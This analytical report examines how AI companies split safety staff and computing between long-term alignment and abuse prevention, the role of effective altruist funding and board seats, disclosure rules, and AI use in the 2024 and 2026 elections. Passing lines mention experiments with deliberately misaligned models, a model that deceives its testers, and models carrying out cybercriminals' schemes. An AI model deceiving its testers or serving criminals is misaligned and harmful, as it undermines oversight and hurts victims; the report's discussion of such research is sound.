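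How OpenAI organises its risk experts matters more than what the change is called. The Next Web gives arguments on both sides. Risk experts who work beside the engineers can get a problem fixed sooner, and a separate department's warnings are easy to ignore. But experts who report to the people launching a product may find it harder to object to the launch, and no single group now compares all the risks. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI slowed its next model in August because of the model's hacking abilities. This was after the reported break-up, so the company could evidently still restrain itself.

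The episode is nearly neutral in the dispute between alignment and abuse prevention. Two of preparedness's three subjects were dangerous misuse, and the third was AI that improves itself. If every specialist kept working on the same subject, the split moved no one between the two sides. It may have reduced the influence of all the specialists, which a headcount does not measure.

Outsiders learned about several of these changes only because employees talked to reporters, and doing so may have become riskier. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported in October that three dismissed workers said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee who knows how many investigators the company has will probably hesitate to tell a journalist.

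### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic has had to disclose more than OpenAI about its size because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which requires a long account of its finances, management and risks for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against other aims. These include the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, who could include a pensioner defrauded with Claude's help. The company therefore has a legal duty to consider both future generations and present victims, but the duty does not specify how much weight to give each.

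Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports from the filing. A safety department would have had to grow more than fivefold to keep its share of the staff. If it had only tripled, Anthropic could truthfully advertise the growth even though safety's share had fallen by nearly half.

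Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). One percent of that is $89.5 million, which would have paid about 600 investigators for those six months at $300,000 a year each. Shifting one percentage point of Anthropic's computing could therefore matter more to an abuse team than any plausible change in its payroll, although computing already under contract is hard to exchange for staff.

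Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Revenue in the first nine months was $33 billion. If the estimate holds for those months, violators paid Anthropic between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion.

Much of that may have little to do with fraud, because Mint thinks the violators probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop those customers from using its product to build a rival one. If it doubled its enforcement staff and assigned every new recruit to catching competitors, a count of that staff would make abuse prevention look twice as strong. The estimate also shows that enforcement costs more than payroll figures suggest, because closing a paying fraudster's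 account reduces revenue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main takeaways from the filing, none of which gives the number of safety employees or safety's share of computing. He argues that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, a prospectus is biased toward understating safety spending, and a press release toward overstating it. A large safety budget helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, but a company courting investors may prefer not to dwell on spending that earns nothing.

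If a company reported the computing costs of research separately from those of serving customers, the figures would still not show how much it spent on safety. Accountants generally group costs by their role in the business. A classifier that checks customers' requests runs on the machines that answer them, so its cost would probably appear under serving customers. The cost of an alignment experiment would probably appear under research, together with the far larger cost of training the next model.

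Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of effort. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) describes an amended filing in which Anthropic disclosed that its internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, had exceeded its monthly spending on personnel since April 2026. The comparison overstates spending on Claude relative to staff, because the personnel figure excludes pay in shares and the list price is probably well above what the computing costs Anthropic. Still, the value of internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, and the company uses Claude for safety audits among other tasks. Ten alignment researchers with thousands of AI agents may run more experiments than fifty did by hand, yet a count of employees would show an 80% cut.

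In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, nearly 3% of its 5,300 employees, to security, reliability and privacy. The transfer was large compared with the teams described so far, but reliability mostly means keeping the service running, and privacy means protecting customers' data. Security includes stopping thieves from copying the models, which matters for catastrophic misuse because a thief would not run Anthropic's classifiers. All 150 engineers work on safety if the term is defined broadly, though the transfer might have added nobody to alignment or abuse prevention in the strict sense.

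Anthropic's staff who work on abuse are mainly on its Safeguards team. Some write rules for customers and build classifiers, while its threat-intelligence investigators trace malicious users and publish reports on them. The company's total of 5,300 staff does not show how many people do either job.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their team had grown by 39% the previous year and by 37% so far that year. Together those rates imply that the team nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90), but without the starting number, a reader cannot tell whether it grew from 20 people to 38 or from 100 to 190. There is also no obvious comparable figure for Google's abuse prevention.

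Facebook, now Meta, announced in 2021 that 40,000 people worked on its safety and security, two hundred times Kolter's figure for OpenAI. The 40,000 included many outside contractors, and most of the work concerned posts and accounts on social networks, so the ratio does not measure how seriously each company took AI safety. The figure suggests how many people a company may hire to prevent abuse when billions of people use its products and governments and advertisers complain about the results.

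There appears to be no comparable figure for either kind of work at xAI. The table lists the main figures and team changes since 2024.

| Company | Date | Measure | Source | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 30 people, down to about 16 | Goldman, from Kokotajlo | Staff working on the safety of AGI |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | Growth of 39%, then 37% | Shah and colleagues | One alignment team, with no base number |
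| OpenAI | Early 2026 | 7 people moved | Platformer | The mission alignment team |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 200 people | The Verge's live blog, from Kolter | All safety groups, including investigations |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Preparedness work split by subject | The Next Web | A change of structure, with no headcount |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | The Indian Express | All computing and infrastructure |
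| Anthropic | 2026 | 5% to 7% of revenue | Mint | Payments from customers who broke the rules |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5,300 people | IBTimes UK | All employees |

No row gives separate figures for work on long-term alignment and work on present abuse at the same company on the same date. The closest is Kolter's figure of 200, which combines the two.

### Papers and threat reports

Published research is easier to count than staff, and two studies have counted it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research meant to make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely, which leaves out most work on ordinary fraud. It sorts the papers into nine approaches.

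Delaney and colleagues also asked whether companies would have commercial reasons to pursue each approach later. They found three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: the safety of many AI systems interacting, designs that are safe from the start, and deliberately creating misaligned models for study, which Superalignment had planned to do. This supports the argument that companies neglect the parts of alignment that earn nothing. However, the sample ended in mid-2024, and Anthropic and others have since published experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

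*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compares research on the stages before and after an AI product's release. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about 12% of a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear once people use the products, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on misinformation, on persuasive and addictive features, and on the use of AI in medicine and finance.

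The study is the best quantitative support for the employees' 2023 complaint, and it covers several companies. But it measures only research, and it counts methods that make today's chatbots more useful as "alignment". Companies would have published many of the alignment papers even without effective altruists on staff. A decline in papers about bias also does not necessarily mean less fraud investigation, which was never a large subject of corporate research.

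Publication counts understate abuse prevention work, mainly because researchers and investigators produce different things. A hypothetical company might employ ten alignment researchers and ten abuse investigators. In a year, the researchers publish eight papers. The investigators close 3,000 accounts, pass some names to the police and publish one threat report that describes a dozen cases. Measured by publications, alignment would appear to receive eight-ninths of the effort, though the two teams are the same size.

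Victims may also not want their messages published, and the police may ask the company to delay publication. Investigators keep their detection methods quiet, and Delaney and colleagues note a similar reason for secrecy in some of the research they studied, since people who intend misuse can learn from a paper on preventing it. An alignment researcher who finds that a model deceives its testers usually has less reason to hide the method, though the company may dislike the publicity.

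Publications can undercount alignment work too. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If so, OpenAI's papers from that period understate its long-term work. This partly offsets the undercount of abuse prevention, but nobody knows how large either bias is. The undercount of abuse prevention is probably larger, because most abuse investigations would never have become papers under any policy.

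The number of threat reports depends on how many investigators are looking for abuse. If a team doubles in size and publishes more cases, readers may wrongly conclude that the product has become more dangerous.

### What companies must disclose

As of early November 2026, no AI company appears to have published the figures both sides want, the shares of its computing that go to alignment and to abuse prevention, in a safety framework, a legal filing or anywhere else. OpenAI came closest when it said that safety reasoning took up to 16% of the compute in some launches, but that statement concerned particular products. The figure of 1% to 2% for Superalignment came from people close to the team.

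The law mostly does not require AI companies to disclose how they divide staff and computing between long-term alignment and present abuse. American securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to state how many people it employs if the number is material to investors, but they do not require a breakdown by purpose. Anthropic could therefore disclose that it has 5,300 employees without disclosing how many investigate fraud.

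California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A fraud ring that steals $2 million from pensioners falls far below that threshold. Developers therefore publish many documents under the law about the dangers that worry effective altruists and almost none about scams, so a reader who judged priorities from those documents would wrongly conclude that companies hardly worked on scams. The law does not require developers to disclose the number of staff or share of compute they devote to either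 kind of work.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to give the people who manage "systemic" risks appropriate staff, money and computing. These risks include loss of control, help with weapons, large-scale hacking and the manipulation of large populations, so the promise covers some political manipulation but little everyday fraud. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The office may therefore be able to ask how a company divides its computing, but abuse investigators and alignment researchers have no right to see the answer.

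## Whether effective altruist money and staff explain the division

No company publishes how it divides its safety staff, so nobody can directly measure effective altruism's effect on the division. People connected with the movement have donated to AI companies, bought shares in them, sat on their boards and worked for them. These roles give them very different amounts of power. For example, a donor can ask for a board seat, and an employee who becomes a team's manager decides whom it hires next.

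### A grant and a seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three equal yearly payments. It expected the partnership that came with the grant to matter more than the money. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy counted deliberate misuse among the risks of AI, but nothing Karnofsky planned to argue for concerned customers who abuse a product.

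OpenAI had no product for customers to abuse when it received the $30 million from Open Philanthropy. It was still a nonprofit research laboratory and did not open its developer platform until June 2020, so the grant can hardly have reduced the number of abuse investigators. Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*), so he served for about a year while OpenAI had paying customers. He could have had influence after he left if he helped decide what OpenAI meant by safety before it had an abuse team. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but it does not seem to have published a detailed answer.

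The seat was cheap compared with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which had reached $13 billion by November 2023, more than 400 times the grant, and had not brought Microsoft a seat. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued instead that the funder paid too much. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't much need the money and mainly gained an endorsement. If he was right, the grant may have mattered most to job applicants, because those worried about extinction could now see OpenAI as a respectable place to work.

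Some OpenAI researchers had also helped shape Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its advisers' views when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the laboratories most worth joining. The grant is therefore weak evidence that outsiders brought concern about advanced AI into OpenAI.

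### Shares in Anthropic

Effective altruists helped to finance Anthropic from the start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. Semafor reports that Tallinn has put millions into nonprofits linked to the movement. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in 2022.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, eight months before Anthropic opened Claude to the general public, so Bankman-Fried was gone before Anthropic had many customers to police. Mathews and Goldman report that the sale of FTX's stake in 2024 brought in $884 million, which went towards repaying the exchange's customers. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises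 hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. It is unclear how much of Anthropic is still owned by Tallinn.

Shareholders have the usual reasons to want fraudsters off a product, so these investments do little to explain why a company would neglect fraud. The investments probably had a larger effect by helping a company with Anthropic's priorities get started.

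### Directors and trustees

OpenAI had six directors when the board dismissed Altman, and how many of them were effective altruists depends on what qualifies someone as one. Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Adam D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Sutskever had no reported post in the movement, and the Wall Street Journal wrote only that his concerns "mirrored" those of effective altruists.

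| What qualifies a director | Who qualifies | Votes out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Work for an organisation in the movement | Toner, McCauley | 2 |
| That, or a business tie to Moskovitz | Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo | 3 |
| Either of those, or similar fears about AI | Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo, Sutskever | 4 |

Dismissing Altman took four votes, so people who worked in the movement could not have done it alone. Sharing the movement's fears about AI is also poor evidence of belonging to it. Altman himself signed a public statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so by that test he would count as a member too. The same problem arises with some of OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to a political committee that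 favours stricter safety rules. The largest donor, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, but neither his donation nor his work shows that he is an effective altruist.

Whatever the directors believed, they had little to do with vacancies on the abuse team. Their main power was over the chief executive, and they lost when they used it. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

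Anthropic's directors may weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits, but the company worried that nothing made them answerable to the public. It therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company's success. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

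Without the founders' agreement, the trustees can be sure of choosing only three of Anthropic's seven directors, one short of a majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees elect three directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding just over half of those shareholders' votes. The trustees also nominate the seventh, but a board committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, will sit on it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust altogether if the employees side with them.

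People from the movement have served on both Anthropic's board and the Trust. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board until 2024. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a trustee from the Trust's early days. He has since left, as has Kanika Bahl, who runs the antipoverty charity Evidence Action, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, has joined. In Anthropic's announcement of the changes, the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, credited Robinson and Bahl with helping to appoint directors such as Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Kreps and Hastings would be odd choices for trustees who wanted to take resources from abuse prevention to protect the far future. Mowshowitz, who wants the Trust to worry more about AI, complains that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

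### Careers, forums and conferences

A movement influences everyday decisions more through recruitment than through a board seat, because researchers choose projects and interview applicants every week. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that might reduce existential risk, and online forums have long pointed readers towards the major laboratories. Funding made this advice easier to follow. *Gods and Demons* reports that effective altruist funding for AI safety research passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supplied much of the increase.

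If a foundation pays fifty graduates to study alignment for a year, a company that hires five of them gets researchers it did not have to train. Nobody runs a comparable programme for investigators of romance scams, so the company has to recruit them from banks, police forces and social media companies. An executive with no opinion about extinction could still hire more alignment researchers because more good ones apply. This is the most convincing version of the charge against effective altruism, and it does not require a conspiracy or a committed believer in charge of the budget.

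Anthropic still has ties to effective altruism. Nearly 30 of its employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's Superintelligence Labs combined. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate an embarrassing connection. Thirty people are a small part of a company that employed 5,300 by September. If members of the movement shape Anthropic's hiring, it is probably because a few of them hold senior positions.

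Karnofsky is the clearest example of a senior employee with ties to effective altruism. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Mathews and Goldman describe this as work on "trust and safety issues", although the policy is mostly about catastrophes. He led development of the version that took effect in February 2026. If such a policy requires a defence against biological weapons before a release, the staff who build that defence have a claim on chips and engineers that fraud investigators lack. Writing the policy gives Karnofsky more direct influence over Anthropic's budget than his seat on OpenAI's board gave him over OpenAI's.

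### What Anthropic's leaders say, and what they give

Anthropic's leaders have ties to effective altruism, though they keep their distance from the name. Dario Amodei, the co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Dario's sister Daniela is married to Karnofsky, but she told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated.

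Signing the pledge is public, so it is one of the few signs of commitment that outsiders can count. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, gives a figure of more than 60 signatories among current and former Anthropic employees. Even if all of them still work there, they are only about 1% of the present workforce. The count misses people who share the movement's views but have not signed, and the true number of signatories could be in the hundreds, according to Transformer.

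Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, worth $112 billion at the offering price. According to Fortune (2026), Daniela Amodei says the founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run. The pledges are "voluntary, revocable" (the headline of Canelakes 2026), and their value moves with the share price, which fell below the offering price within a week.

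The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and matches its employees' gifts of stock. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates that the fund is worth about $80 billion, that employees may have pledged $23 billion, and that the company's matching gifts could add $53 billion. Anthropic gives three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate, and one for each that newer staff donate. At those rates, if both estimates use the same share price, about two-thirds of the $23 billion comes from longer-serving staff, who joined when Anthropic was small and its ties to the movement were probably closest. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations.

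In 2017 a charity gave money to an AI company and received a board seat, but by 2026 Anthropic's employees were preparing to donate to effective altruist charities. These donations cannot explain how Anthropic divided its budget in earlier years, but they could give its employees influence over the movement, including organisations that judge Anthropic's safety. To avoid such influence, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Some other groups have no published policy on such donations.

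The new money might also reach people harmed by present AI. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives workers whose jobs AI disrupts as an example of people the fund might help. But although a charity can help a fraud victim, it can't read the messages of the AI company's customer who committed the fraud, so donations can't replace investigators inside the company.

### The investors' complaint

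Some of the movement's harshest critics in 2023 thought it had made AI companies too careful. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among the first to invest in OpenAI's for-profit arm, wrote in The Information after Altman was fired that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI. The week before the firing, he had dismissed concerns about OpenAI's unusual structure, asking who cared about it when the aim was to change the world. Marc Andreessen, another venture capitalist, had argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

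If a new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a cautious board holds it back for three months, 250 people die whom it would have saved. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay still saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 32 million. An effective altruist may find a reduction of that size easy to believe and Khosla may find it absurd, but neither can measure it.

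Defenders of the movement answer that it noticed something important early. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published three days after the dismissal, harshly criticises how the board handled it but argues that effective altruists were right to prepare for rapid progress before most people had seen a large language model. The worst cases it considers worth planning for include models that carry out schemes for cybercriminals and spread personalised propaganda, so such planning covers abuse as well as extinction.

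The investors and the employees who spoke to the Journal both blamed effective altruism but wanted different things. The employees wanted more people to police OpenAI's products. In his manifesto, Andreessen lists both "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he accuses of demoralising society, so a company run on his principles would not help the abuse team either.

The movement probably didn't slow products down overall, either. The Atlantic reported, and Platformer repeated, that OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because it feared that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. If so, people who had left OpenAI over safety helped to speed up the release of a product whose users the abuse team then had to police. Investors may still be right that the directors' ideas endangered OpenAI as a business, since within days nearly all its staff threatened to leave.

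### Three predictions

If effective altruism caused the disparity, abuse prevention at OpenAI should have gained resources after the movement's allies left the board in November 2023. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo, whose tie was to Moskovitz's business and not to the movement's organisations, stayed. In the following weeks OpenAI appeared to drop its search for a head of trust and safety, and six months later it closed Superalignment. The closure is the stronger evidence, because if the two kinds of work had been competing for the same posts, closing the team should have freed some for investigators, but OpenAI assigned the researchers to other research.

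Abuse work did grow later, and by 2026 OpenAI had specialists in scams, child safety and election interference. This growth is weak support for the prediction because other changes could also explain it. OpenAI had only about 700 employees in November 2023, and its staff and number of users have since grown enormously. There was also an election, and lawmakers began to ask questions. Counting investigators alone would also be misleading, because a team can grow while its share of the staff falls.

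Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic over the same years would be fairer, because Anthropic kept its ties to the movement. If the number of investigators had quadrupled at both companies, the departures from OpenAI's board would not explain the increase. Neither company has published these numbers. Even a good comparison would test only the influence of directors, because the alignment researchers whom the movement had encouraged to join OpenAI still worked there the day after Altman returned, and many stayed for months.

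A second prediction is that Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement, should do less against misuse than its rivals. The evidence does not clearly support this. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers against weapons-related requests and then cut the cost of running them, and its investigators publish reports on malicious users. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus describes strict guardrails and programmes that restrict risky uses to trusted customers. In the same prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who break the rules. Without a figure from a rival, nobody can tell whether this reflects lax enforcement or unusually honest counting.

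A narrower prediction, that the movement draws effort away from fraud and towards misuse that could kill millions, fits the evidence better. Anthropic's classifiers are consistent with it. But OpenAI also built a team around catastrophic misuse and kept it for more than two years after the board changed, so the emphasis is not unique to the company closest to the movement. Anthropic's customers may also affect how much fraud it has to investigate. Dario Amodei told Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of the company's revenue that year came from businesses that build its models into their own products, and those businesses may catch some fraud themselves. A smaller team of investigators at Anthropic could therefore reflect its customer base rather than the movement's philosophy.

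The remaining prediction is that companies without ties to the movement should do more against abuse. Meta's AI work seems to contradict this. In November 2023, the month of the crisis at OpenAI, Platformer noted a report in The Information that Meta had split up the team responsible for understanding and preventing harms from AI and moved employees to its generative AI group. Effective altruists had no evident role in that decision, and the staff went to product work. Meta did announce 40,000 safety workers in 2021, but most of them policed its social networks.

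xAI would be a second test, but it has published no comparable staffing figure, and it is not clearly free of the movement either. Musk, its founder, once recommended a book by MacAskill as "a close match for my philosophy". Google has both an alignment team with some connection to the movement and large product divisions that fight fraud, so it fits on either side of the comparison. With so few companies and such different products, Meta's reorganisation counts against the idea that only effective altruists neglect present harms, but it cannot show that they have no effect.

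### Other explanations

Investigators may be hard to hire, because the work is distressing and calls for unusual experience. But 2023 was a good year to look for them, since large technology companies had been cutting trust-and-safety teams and some of Meta's former staff were starting businesses to sell such work to others. Difficulty in hiring might explain why the top job stayed empty, but it is less likely to explain why the team under it was so small. OpenAI's records would settle whether it lacked applicants or chose to keep the team small, because they would show whether it had opened posts that it could not fill.

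Legal pressure probably explains more, especially about timing. In 2023 few people had sued an AI company over what its customers did, so neglecting abuse cost little, but it can become very expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve complaints about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue. Anthropic now warns its investors that people harmed by its models could sue, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. A company that expects such claims has reason to hire investigators whatever its staff believe about the far future. Lawsuits over a catastrophe that has not happened are much rarer, so this pressure should favour abuse prevention over alignment over time.

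The founders' convictions are harder to separate from the movement. OpenAI's founders were already worried about who would control superintelligence in 2015, two years before Karnofsky arrived. Anthropic's founders told Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* that they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students. People with those interests might have founded an alignment team even if effective altruism had never existed, but without a community that agreed with them, they might have been less confident and found fewer people to hire.

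Alignment also helps a company recruit. Leike's remark that the promise of computing had helped retain staff suggests that OpenAI's executives had reason to announce the Superalignment team even if they cared little about its results. This explanation still leaves a role for the movement, because a promise about superintelligence attracts only people who already worry about it, and effective altruists had spent years and a good deal of money increasing their number.

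Product revenue explains the most evidence. It explains why OpenAI refused Superalignment's requests for chips while it was also short of investigators, and why Meta moved people from AI harms to product development. It also explains why companies pay for some kinds of alignment. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), and Anthropic cites the commercial value of its safety research as a reason for keeping that research in-house. Revenue can also weaken abuse prevention. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Cornell professor Sarah Kreps asks whether competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything will lead American companies to reconsider their guardrails.

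Revenue explains less well why OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing to a problem that no customer had. The founders' fears, or a wish to keep researchers who shared them, explain the promise better, and effective altruism contributed to both. It probably influenced which safety researchers OpenAI had and what they worked on. But if effective altruism had vanished in 2022, the executives who turned down Leike's team would have had little more reason to approve an abuse investigator, who would have brought in no more revenue than an alignment researcher did.

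## Which harms occurred and what they imply for priorities

Abuse investigators and alignment researchers bring in little revenue, so the case for hiring them depends mostly on the harm they would prevent. The OpenAI employees who complained in 2023 feared fraud, misuse of the developer platform and manipulation of the 2024 election. Alignment researchers feared that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes. Enough has happened since to test these fears, though researchers have studied elections far more closely than fraud.

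### The elections of 2024

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went through every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reported no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of those, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the deception in each of the other 39 cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI.

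The best-known American case was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and asked people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The street magician who made it said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him could easily have paid a human impersonator instead. The consultant later faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

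The price of a single fake may understate what AI adds. Someone who wanted 10,000 versions of a message, each for a different group of voters, would pay $2 million at $200 each, whereas a chatbot could write them in an afternoon. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making a fake was never the hard part, because its maker still has to get people to see it, and false stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with them. They were surprised that the database had only 78 cases, and acknowledged that it might have missed many.

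Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, similarly found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated disinformation meaningfully affected election results in 2024, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. Misleading AI content was rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and it mostly reached people who agreed with it politically. The American campaign had far more viral AI disinformation than other countries' elections, though still a moderate amount, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the institute's work by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

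Some people suffered in ways that vote counts do not measure. Fake pornography of female British politicians distressed its targets, and Stockwell warned that it could discourage women from standing. One candidate's photograph looked AI-edited, which started a false rumour that his candidacy was fake and led to online abuse. An abuse team that judged its work only by election results would have ignored both cases.

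WIRED's database also contained four fake videos of politicians used in financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan treat scams as a separate problem, because a more realistic video could deceive more victims, and they say that some online platforms arguably invest too little in stopping scammers. Their doubts about election deepfakes therefore do not justify cutting work on fraud. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, later examined financial scams among other misuses of AI in the 2025 elections.

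### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns used AI much more openly in 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. By the last weekend before the 3 November vote, the project had found close to 300, with spending of more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The project finds these ads through news stories, disclaimers and its own viewing, so the real total is higher. Most of the money presumably paid for airtime, not AI.

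The election results cannot show whether the advertisements had a small effect on voters. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and he won. But Democrats won by a landslide that year, and El-Sayed would still have won if an advertisement had cut his lead by one percentage point. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) bases its headline on the impressions of strategists and voters, several of whom found the advertisements absurd. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see an advertisement.

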